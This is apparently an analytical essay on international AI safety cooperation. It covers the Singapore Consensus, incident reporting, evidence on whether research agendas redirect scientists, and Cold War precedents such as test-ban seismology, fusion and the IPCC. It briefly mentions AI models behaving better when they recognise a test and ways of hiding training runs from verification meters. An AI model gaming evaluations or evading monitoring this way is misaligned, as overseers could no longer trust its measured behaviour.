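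The bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing has a different purpose from Wong's pilot. Suppose an American company's AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing would need to hear within hours, over a hotline, that this was an accident. Some weeks later, the pilot's members would want a careful account of which safeguard failed and how to fix it. If the company had stopped the agent before it reached the hospital, there might be no hotline call, but the near miss would still be worth reporting through the pilot.

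Both need a definition of a serious incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Consensus treats such definitions as research problems. Countries that tested incident categories in a pilot would be doing some of that research.

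Wong's pilot is meant for "like-minded" parties, so it may well start without the United States or China. It could still collect useful evidence about their models. Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, noted in September that only a few countries develop many of the models Singapore uses. If a ministry in Singapore and a bank in Oslo reported the same failure in an American or Chinese model, the pilot's members could spot the pattern without the developer's help. To find the cause, they would usually need access to the model, which only the developer could give.

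## Do shared agendas change what researchers work on?

Little evidence yet links any grant or laboratory project to the Singapore Consensus, but a list of research priorities can also have a less visible effect by changing which problems scientists choose. It can do this only through something scientists need or care about. There are at least five possibilities, and each would leave different evidence.

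| Route | How an agenda could use it | What would happen if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funders copy its topics into their calls for proposals | Growth begins with the grants, mostly among people already close to the topic, and may fade when the money ends |
| Prestige | Respected names make a topic look important | Established scientists and newcomers move in, even without new grants |
| Common problems and data | Many groups adopt the same test or dataset | Papers cluster around topics with a usable benchmark |
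| Training | Supervisors and courses steer students | Growth is slow, comes from first-time authors, and lasts |
| Permission | Scientists use the list to show officials that a subject is acceptable | Work grows suddenly where scientists had been cautious and changes little elsewhere |

### What it costs to move a scientist

Economists have studied funding most closely. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's funder of medical research. The NIH lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls, each with roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children.

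Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare subjects that appeared in both. The scores covered 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. He then estimated how much similarity and money each affected the decision to apply, accounting for the number of competitors a scientist would expect.

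Similarity to past work mattered far more. Myers found that an extra standard deviation of similarity was worth as much to a scientist as a fourfold increase in expected grant money. In his example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be very similar to that work, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be of average similarity. The scientist would want about four times the money to prefer the second project, even though the two would look nearly the same to an outsider. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at an extra $1 million a year.

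*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant. Scientists in the paper's data often make changes of that size, so the high cost seems to come from having someone else choose the direction.

To measure the grants' effects, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. He wrote in 2019 that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his lecture slides for *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), he wrote that the changes of direction persist.

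British evidence suggests that the effect of funder-chosen themes fades after the grant ends. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared 10,475 matched scientists, who held either a grant on a theme the funder had chosen or one on a theme of their own. The first group changed their research more during the grant, but both groups tended to return towards their earlier topics afterwards.

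RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland shifted research topics more than open grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' wider output changed little. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023), which compared European and American health funding, likewise found that funders' priorities changed the projects they funded more than the resulting publications. Some researchers may simply describe their existing work in the funder's language.

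In a Swedish study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso found that applicants to targeted calls moved towards the topic of the call more than similar scientists who did not apply. But rejected applicants moved about as far as funded ones. Perhaps writing a proposal is enough to interest someone in a topic, in which case a list of priorities without funding might also change what researchers work on. Or perhaps people apply because they were already moving towards the topic. Mancuso does not claim to have distinguished between these explanations.

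At these prices, Britain's Alignment Project, with about £15 million ($20 million), could pay only five scientists to make a 30% change. AI researchers probably cost less to redirect, though. Someone who switches from one kind of model test to another can usually keep the same computers, while in biomedicine a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000.

### Prestige and newcomers

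The best evidence on prestige comes from scientific prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to the topics their winners were known for. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in each of the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched topics and attracting 37% more new entrants. Almost half of those entrants were publishing for the first time.

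Funding did not explain the difference, at least among the NIH-funded topics, where Jin and colleagues could check. They still describe the link as non-causal. A prize committee may notice that a topic is about to grow rapidly for reasons that don't show in its past growth.

The Singapore Consensus awards no prize, and a place on its list is a much weaker honour. Jin and colleagues also found more growth after prizes that were specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. A list that names most of a field has none of these advantages. A prize for safety research might do more. According to *The “Missing Nobels”* (Gaule, 2026), computer science has few prestigious prizes for its size, and half of today's top prizes were created after 1980, so a new one could become prestigious fairly quickly.

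The figures on newcomers suggest that an agenda is most likely to influence students. They have not yet specialised, so they have no earlier work to abandon and avoid most of the cost that Myers measured. This influence would take years to appear in publications. Neither the grant studies nor the prize study tests whether an agenda can serve as permission to work on a topic, which may matter most between rivals. American health researchers did not need government approval to study brain tumours, but a Chinese scientist working under vague secrecy laws might well value a document with colleagues' names on it.

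### The WHO's list of priority diseases

The World Health Organization's list of priority diseases resembles the Singapore Consensus more closely than a grant or a prize does. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* describes how experts drew up the January 2017 version. They narrowed the candidates through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in successive rounds, then ranked the shortlist against several criteria and settled on ten diseases in a final round. Critics say the Singapore writers avoided making such choices.

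Listing a disease did not clearly lead to more publications on it. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* found that research rates for SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, declined even though both were on the list. The decline is hard to see in raw counts because the total number of papers keeps rising. *Monitoring Symptoms of Infectious Diseases* counted papers from 2000 to 2020 and found few on Nipah, Marburg and several other listed diseases. The number of papers on Ebola rose with the 2013–2016 epidemic.

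About 70% of publications mentioning MERS appeared in 2020, when COVID-19 had increased interest in all coronaviruses. A comparison of the years before and after 2017 would therefore show a very large increase in MERS research, which could be mistaken for an effect of the list.

Outbreaks also influence the lists. *Consequences of Pathogen Lists* recounts how the WHO programme behind this list grew out of the Ebola epidemic. *Research prioritisation in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens* reviewed priority-setting exercises from 1975 to 2022 and found that the diseases with the largest epidemics dominated them before 2020. Only 6% of the reviewed publications included a plan to check progress against the priorities.

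Funding is harder to trace. Pandemic PACT, a database of research grants on infectious diseases, includes only grants that started in 2020 or later, according to *A protocol for a living mapping review of global research funding*, so it has no baseline from before the 2017 list. The publication counts don't prove that the list failed, since there might have been even fewer papers on Nipah without it, but they do suggest that a frightening outbreak changes what researchers work on much more than a well-made ranking does.

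### Earlier agendas in AI safety

The best-known early agenda in AI safety is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in 2016. It named five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, overseeing a system when human feedback is scarce, letting it explore safely, and making it cope with conditions unlike its training.

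The field grew after the 2016 agenda, but that growth had probably already started. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible.

The topics researchers choose match the agenda only loosely. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers by subject for each year from 2020 to 2025.

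| Subject | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Four years after "Concrete Problems", more than half of safety papers were about interpretability, which was not one of its five problems. Robustness was one of the five, and it belongs to the group that grew most. But *Whose Safety?* links that growth to the release of chatbots, which created demand for ways to attack and protect them. In 2016, a safety researcher worried about unfamiliar conditions was more likely to picture a robot in a new building than a user talking a chatbot out of its safeguards.

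A subject's share of papers can also fall without its number of papers falling. If there had been 50 papers in total in 2020 and 1,500 in 2025 (both figures are invented), agent foundations would have had about nine in each year. So most researchers may have kept working on the same subjects while newcomers joined those that chatbots had made urgent.

On this evidence, the companies that released chatbots influenced the field more than any agenda did, because they gave researchers both a problem to work on and a system to study. Their staff also wrote agendas and then carried them out. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI the following year, which bears directly on the problem of scarce feedback. The agenda may have encouraged that work, or it may have described what they already planned to do. The influence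 of public funders is harder to judge because Britain's fund and the EU's tender both date from 2025 and would barely have affected papers from that year.

### Why a before-and-after count misleads

Suppose a topic is growing by 50% a year when a committee puts it on a list. A year later, the committee can truthfully report 50% more papers, although the growth rate hasn't changed. Lists are especially prone to this problem because experts tend to choose topics that already interest them. The Singapore writers drew largely on earlier agendas, so most of their topics had supporters before the conference. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that safety and robustness were among the fastest-growing topics in AI research.

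Funding data cannot show on their own whether a shared agenda changed what researchers work on. In *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, Klavans and Boyack (2017) assigned $203 billion of funding to 91,726 topics across science. A topic's existing prominence, which reflects its visibility and momentum, explained more than a third of the variation in current or future funding. If grants for a topic on the Singapore list increase, funders may be responding to the same excitement as the list's writers, rather than to the list.

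The NIH calls were better suited to a study of influence, because staff told Myers they had designed the calls partly to fill gaps where the NIH had no active grants. A study can also underestimate a committee's influence. A committee that meets just after a scare may list a topic when interest is at its peak, and interest will then fall whatever the committee does, as may have happened with SARS.

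### A fair test for the Singapore Consensus

A test of the Consensus would compare listed topics with similar ones that the writers left out, as the prize study did. It would suit the 2026 edition better than the first, because anyone picking topics from 2025 now could choose those that have already grown. The testers would publish their topic definitions before counting papers. Readers who did not know which topics were on the list would then sort the papers by topic, including those in Chinese.

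Finding comparison topics would be the hardest part, because the Consensus leaves out so little. Defences against harmful distillation are one candidate, since the 2026 edition dropped them. The safety of self-driving cars is another, though it may be too different from the listed topics to follow the same trend. Each comparison topic should have grown at about the same rate as its listed partner for several years before July 2026. The prize study used ten years, but this field is too young for that.

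Papers by conference participants need a separate count, because participants may have proposed subjects they were already about to study. "Concrete Problems" may likewise have proposed research that its own writers were about to do. A paper would count as a participant's if any of its authors had contributed to the document.

The figures below are invented. Assume that both groups of topics had been growing at the same rate until the list came out.

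| Invented figures | Papers in the year before | Papers two years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed topics, participants | 20 | 50 | 150% |
| Listed topics, others | 80 | 130 | 63% |
| Comparison topics, participants | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Comparison topics, others | 80 | 120 | 50% |

Papers on the listed topics rose from 100 to 180. Comparison topics that were not on the list grew by 50%, so the listed topics would probably have reached 150 without the Consensus. That leaves 30 of the 80 additional papers above the trend. Participants wrote 20 of these, publishing 50 papers where the trend predicted 30. Everyone else published 130 where the trend predicted 120, so only 10 papers suggest that the list influenced people who had no part in writing it.

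Even those 10 could be due to chance, since a count of 130 papers typically varies by about 11. The testers would need many pairs of topics to tell a small effect from none. They would also have to check whether the list had drawn researchers away from the comparison topics. If five papers moved from an unlisted topic to a listed one, the gap would widen by ten without any increase in research.

The 20 extra papers by participants may still be useful evidence. If the organisers recorded which invited scientists could not come, the testers could compare them with the participants, much as Myers compared winners with equally good losers. Sorting the other 10 papers by author would help to show how the list worked. Papers by first-time authors would suggest that it worked through training or prestige. More papers by Chinese scientists who had previously avoided a subject would suggest that the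 list gave them permission to study it, particularly if scientists in countries with looser rules showed no similar change.

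## What earlier international science programmes show

It will take years to find out whether the Singapore Consensus changed what scientists study, but earlier joint research programmes between rival states are old enough to judge. Five are relevant to AI: the International Geophysical Year, seismology for monitoring nuclear tests, fusion research, American help with locks for nuclear weapons, and climate research. They differ in who chose the topics, who paid, what the participants withheld, what they produced, and whether scientists or politicians acted first.

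People who look for precedents tend to remember the ones that worked, so these cases are better evidence of how rivals can cooperate than of how often they do.

### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year ran for 18 months, from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from 67 nations made coordinated observations in 11 disciplines after seven years of planning, according to NASA.

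Scientists proposed the International Geophysical Year (IGY) and chose its topics, but politics determined which countries took part. *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008) traces the proposal to a small private gathering in Silver Spring, Maryland, in April 1950. The Soviet Union joined after Stalin's death, and *Between Stalinism and Infrastructural Globalism* describes how large shared scientific projects were to become part of Soviet diplomacy after a 1955 conference in Geneva. The People's Republic of China had prepared to take part but withdrew in 1957 because the organisers admitted Taiwan.

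During the International Geophysical Year, countries mostly paid for their own stations and expeditions, often through their armed forces. *The International Geophysical Year (IGY), 1957-58* reports that the American military led the expedition to Antarctica. Participants sent their observations to World Data Centers, including one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, so that no single government could deny the others access to the data.

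During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, the United States and the Soviet Union shared data about the Earth but kept secret the rockets that helped collect some of it. Both had announced that they would launch satellites during the year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 without waiting for the Americans, on a rocket its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

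Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year* (2026) credits the year with leading directly to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserved the continent for peaceful research. This may slightly overstate the link, since the seven governments that claimed parts of Antarctica had their own reasons to want a settlement. The size of the programme is also uncertain. *Sixtieth anniversary of the International Geophysical Year (1957–2017)* (Lyubovtseva, Gvishiani and colleagues, 2020) gives about 300,000 scientists, while the encyclopedia article that describes the Antarctic expedition gives just over 60,000 scientists and technicians.

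The comparison with AI is weak in most respects. Public bodies held the knowledge, and hardly anyone could make money from a measurement of the upper atmosphere. Neighbouring stations could check each other's readings. Each country also needed the others' data, because nobody can map the Earth's magnetic field from one territory. AI incident records come closest to this, since a failure seen in one country may be a warning to the others. The slow timetable would not work for AI, since a plan made seven years before the second Singapore conference would date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

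### Seismology and the test ban

Research on detecting nuclear tests is the closest precedent for the power meters and other tools that could verify claims about AI. It began in April 1958, when President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts to study whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev at first refused, saying a ban was a political matter, then agreed.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two sides bargained over the size of a monitoring network. Soviet delegates wanted 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that reliable detection of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. The head of the British delegation suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he believed could identify 90% of events equivalent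 to five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his proposal.

The scientists were all working from the records of a single underground nuclear test. When the United States carried out more tests that October, its experts announced that the proposed network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Soviet delegates refused to consider the new data because the Americans had used a different type of seismometer. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth (1998) found that scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data.

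Some of the American figures were badly wrong. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero.

Further damage came when an American physicist calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets were outraged that a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Anyone who develops verification for AI will have the same problem, because a good test of a detector includes attempts to fool it. Beijing could read an American paper on hiding training runs from a power meter as an accusation of cheating or as instructions for it.

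### What the money bought

The failure in Geneva led the US government to spend far more on seismology. In 1959, a panel that the White House appointed recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, up from about $0.7 million a year in government funding. Richards and Zavales report that the government spent the recommended sums, and that the work helped turn seismology into a modern quantitative science.

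Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs, most of them outside the United States. The network also helped geologists work out how continents move. *Seismograph Diplomacy* reports that Washington presented it to the host countries as an advance in basic seismology without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. The host countries' scientists got useful instruments and data, but a government that discovered such an omission today would have good reason to refuse the next offer.

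The research also showed that a formula calibrated at one test site can easily give misleading results at another. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude of its seismic waves, using a formula of the form m = A + B log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The values of A and B depend on the rock. In 1960 both sides were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. Later research changed estimates of the yield that corresponded to this limit.

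| Formula | Basis | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | American estimate around 1959 | About 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, reported in 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, reported in 1992 | About 2.5 kilotons |

The same limit would have allowed American explosions four times as large as Soviet ones. An AI agreement could contain a similar mistake if inspectors took a threshold based on training in an American data centre and applied it to a Chinese one with different chips.

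The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but the chance to ban them had passed. Nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty.

### Whether science or politics blocked the ban

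Richards and Zavales think that the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete test ban in 1963. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) blames politics for the lack of a ban in the years after that. Its main evidence concerns a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. It based its estimates of the size of Soviet tests largely on experience in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves, and corrected for only about half of the difference between the test sites that the data suggested. The need for a correction was already known, because in 1965 the Nevada formula had given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

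Officials also assumed that a state could exploit measurement uncertainty to cheat. They said that an explosion measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, because the method was accurate only to within a factor of two. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a state planning a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 that it would measure 150 or below, and the same chance that it would appear to exceed 600. Combining independent methods reduces the uncertainty. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2^(1/√n), or about 1.5 for three methods.

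This reply only partly applies to AI, because a developer knows exactly how efficiently its chips ran, whereas a Soviet commander could not know which way the seismic error would fall. If inspectors have to guess the chips' efficiency, the developer can work out how much undeclared training would fit within their margin of error.

Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on test-ban verification, so neither was neutral. However, they quote a former Pentagon official who said much the same about his colleagues' motives. Their case is convincing for the 1980s, when verification methods were good. It is less so for 1958, when experts had data from only one explosion, and AI verification today is closer to that situation.

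### Twenty years of tests, and two explosions

Some scientists kept working whether or not a treaty was in sight. Console's *The GSE Story* reports that Sweden proposed international monitoring in March 1976, and that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts that July. Governments gave the group its mandate, but it had long terms and could choose its own leaders. It met for twenty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War, and Soviet scientists took part.

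The group designed a system for exchanging data and tried it out in 1984, in 1991 and again from 1995. National institutes provided most of the resources. The United States paid for one of the best-known installations, a seismic array 110 kilometres wide in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recall in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the American funder cut back the array in 1976 when its priorities changed.

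In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 158 votes to 3. The treaty's monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work and has since detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty has never come into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The scientific work was ready for negotiators to use when a treaty became politically possible, but it could not make governments ratify it.

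The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much shorter. American and Soviet teams each took their own instruments to the other's test site and measured one nuclear explosion there. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says comparing the measurements let the two governments agree on how to verify the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

The governments paid and set the terms, but private scientists had done the preparatory work. From 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences worked together on monitoring, and in September 1987 their scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the main Soviet test site to study the signals. An earlier official plan had been less successful. In 1979 the Soviets accepted a US proposal for a seismic station in the Soviet Union, but the United States then found that its own technology controls,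 which it had tightened after the invasion of Afghanistan, prevented it from supplying the equipment. American chip controls could easily block the equipment for a joint AI verification project in the same way.

The explosion in Nevada cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Kazakhstan. Both delegations included intelligence agents, as the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records, and the visitors caused tension among the workers in Nevada. The experiment still went ahead, which suggests that rivals can tolerate some spying if they control where the visitors go and what they measure.

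Washington favoured a method that used a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. This method put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers, which American officials had called unreliable, put it at 140. The United States later refused to release data on the Soviet explosion, although Moscow had given permission. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration liked the cable because it works only on tests that a country announces in advance, and so could not help monitor a complete ban.

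This experiment's most lasting result may have been the working relationship between Russian and American weapons scientists. Both sides date that cooperation from the experiment and the talks that followed, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

Unlike with AI, states held nearly all the relevant knowledge about nuclear testing, and no company lost sales when a rival learned the size of a bomb. Scientists could calibrate their instruments on explosions of known size. They also had decades to improve their methods, because an underground explosion produced the same kinds of waves in 1988 as in 1958. A detector of AI training, by contrast, may stop working when developers change how they train models.

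### Fusion research

Fusion releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all began researching controlled fusion in secret, partly because a fusion reactor might produce material for bombs. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov unexpectedly described his country's work in a lecture at Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory. By the time a large conference met in Geneva in 1958, all three countries had lifted most of their secrecy.

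The states gave up little by declassifying their fusion research. Scientists had found that a working reactor was much further off than they had hoped, so there was no product to protect. The design of fusion bombs stayed secret.

Ten years later Soviet physicists reported that a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak had heated its fuel to around ten million degrees, far hotter than any comparable Western device had. Many Western scientists suspected a measurement error. In 1969 a British team took several tonnes of equipment to Moscow to check. They fired a laser through the hot gas and recorded the light that its electrons scattered. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the width of that range gives the temperature. The Soviet claim was correct, and laboratories around the world soon began to build tokamaks. Princeton converted its main machine within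 about a year.

This visit is a good model for testing a rival's AI system. The visitors used an instrument they trusted on the host's machine, and in a few months they settled a question that more Soviet papers would not have. A foreign institute could do something similar by running its own private tests on a Chinese or American model. However, the Soviet physicists wanted the visitors to succeed, because confirmation would make their hosts famous. A company would likewise welcome a test that might show its model to be the best, but not one that might show it to be dangerous.

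Politicians later built on the scientists' success. Reagan and Gorbachev backed international work on fusion at their 1985 summit, which led to ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The European Union, as host, covers about 45% of the cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by supplying components. All members have access to the technology.

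Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER as an example of rivals sharing a cost too high for one of them alone, but they note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private companies are on course to overtake it. A joint AI laboratory with seven members, each insisting on building its share, would probably fall behind much faster. Fusion was also easy to share for decades because nobody could sell it, whereas companies were already selling AI before there was any treaty to share the research.

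### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a device that stops anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. Early ones were little more than combination locks on the arming circuit. Later versions were built deep inside the warhead and could disable it after several wrong guesses.

In the early 1960s, the United States explained the basic idea behind its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. American officials set this agenda alone, and the political decision came first. They had funded the original research, and they shared the principle but kept their weapon designs secret. Soviet engineers had to build their own locks, so it is hard to say how much the explanation helped.

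*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of such cooperation, explains why sharing complex safety technologies requires more trust than sharing simple ones. Engineers can build a simple device from a description, but a complex one has to fit the particular weapon, and its makers rely on know-how they cannot easily write down. To pass it on, they would have to work alongside their foreign colleagues, usually after years of contact.

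The argument fits what happened after the Cold War. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on warhead safety and security, which involved much more than describing a lock. Their scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment and its follow-up talks.

Ding treats the Chinese case as a failure. American and Chinese weapons laboratories started an exchange programme in 1994, but it ended within a few years amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The two sides never shared advanced safety devices. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn in fields where the United States was pre-eminent, so Americans could reasonably worry that most of the knowledge would go to China.

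Pakistan is another discouraging case. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering it such locks but worried about legal limits on helping another country with its weapons. Pakistani officers feared that an American device might contain a hidden way to switch their weapons off. The United States paid for training and physical security equipment instead. A Chinese data centre manager might have the same fear about an American verification chip.

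Simpler cooperation with China proved more durable. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises a programme that Stanford ran with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020 on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the American and Chinese governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. By 2026 strategic competition had derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, though experts from both countries still met at the centre that July.

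Ding's explanation is plausible but hard to test with so few cases. The locks became more complex over the same decades that politics changed, and a spy scandal might have ended the Chinese exchange even if the technology had been simple. Ding also explains more about whether a transfer can work than about whether a government will want it.

By this argument, AI cooperation would start with shared formats for reporting incidents and leave tamper-proof chips until engineers have worked together for some time. However, many AI safety methods are simple to describe and also improve the product, so a country that shares them could lose customers. Sharing nuclear locks did not carry this risk because the locks had no commercial value.

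### Climate research

Climate science has separate bodies for planning research and for reporting what is known. The World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions created the World Climate Research Programme in 1980 to coordinate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report divide the work in roughly the same way.

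Scientists raised the problem of climate change first and still choose most of the research topics. Governments set up the IPCC partly to keep some control over how scientists advised them, and their representatives approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This slows the work, but governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved. The International AI Safety Report gives its writers full control over its content, so governments are less committed to its findings.

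The World Climate Research Programme has only a small budget for meetings and coordination, and national science budgets pay for nearly all the research. The programme has still shaped what laboratories do. Since the 1990s it has organised comparisons in which modelling groups from many countries, including the United States and China, run the same experiments on their own climate models and publish the results. For example, every group might raise carbon dioxide by 1% a year and report how much its model warms. The groups can then study why their models disagree.

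AI laboratories could copy this fairly directly, using common test protocols like those the 2026 Singapore Consensus proposes. The main difficulty is that an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that does not arise with climate models. Climate groups also have little reason to hide a bad result, since they are not selling the model.

Armed forces withheld some relevant data. The US Navy kept its submarines' measurements of Arctic ice secret until the 1990s, then released many of them to scientists. By then the Cold War was over and the old records revealed little about current patrols. Delayed release might also work for AI incident reports, if developers published the details once they had fixed the flaw.

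The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising. The research made the problem much harder to deny, but most of the cost of solving it fell on industries and voters who had not taken part in the science. Agreement among AI researchers would leave a similar gap between those who agree and those who bear the cost if companies had to delay profitable products. Each full IPCC assessment also takes five years or more, which would be far too slow for AI.

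### Who accepts the comparison with AI

Bucknall and colleagues make the fullest use of these precedents, grouping them by why rivals cooperate: to manage a risk that no one can handle alone, to share a technology when the leader also benefits, to reduce uncertainty about each other, or to split a cost. They treat the nuclear locks as an example of a leader sharing for its own benefit, and the International Space Station and ITER as examples of splitting a cost. The precedents show that governments have cooperated for each reason at least once. Because they list no failed attempts, we can't tell how strong a reason has to be before rivals will cooperate.

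Others use existing institutions as models. The International AI Safety Report drew on the UN's climate panel, and Singapore's foreign minister on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Yang rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI models are much more widespread. Vaynman and Volpe's point about dual-use technology leads to a related objection, since underground nuclear explosions do not resemble ordinary civilian activity, whereas banks and hospitals routinely use AI.

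These objections are strong reasons not to copy a whole treaty, but they matter less for particular techniques, such as letting a sceptical visitor bring their own instrument or running the same experiment in every laboratory. The table gives short judgements on how the conditions that made such techniques work compare with those in AI today.

| Case | Who held the knowledge | Immediate commercial value | Could rivals check the results? | Speed of the field |
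|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Geophysical Year | Academies, universities and armed forces | Little | Yes, from shared data and neighbouring stations | Slow enough for seven years of planning |
| Monitoring of nuclear tests | States, with university seismologists | Little | Poorly in 1958; well once they had calibrated their instruments | Slow: 38 years from the first conference to a full test ban |
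| Fusion | State laboratories; companies only recently | None for decades | Yes, as the British team did in Moscow | Slow |
| Nuclear locks | States and their weapons laboratories | None | They could check the idea, but not whether the other side used it | Slow, though the locks grew more complex |
| Climate research | Universities and public institutes | Little for the researchers | Yes, against observations and other models | Slow: five years or more for each full assessment |
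| AI today | Mostly companies | Very high | For open-weight models and published methods, often; for closed models and data centres, rarely | Very fast: open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months |
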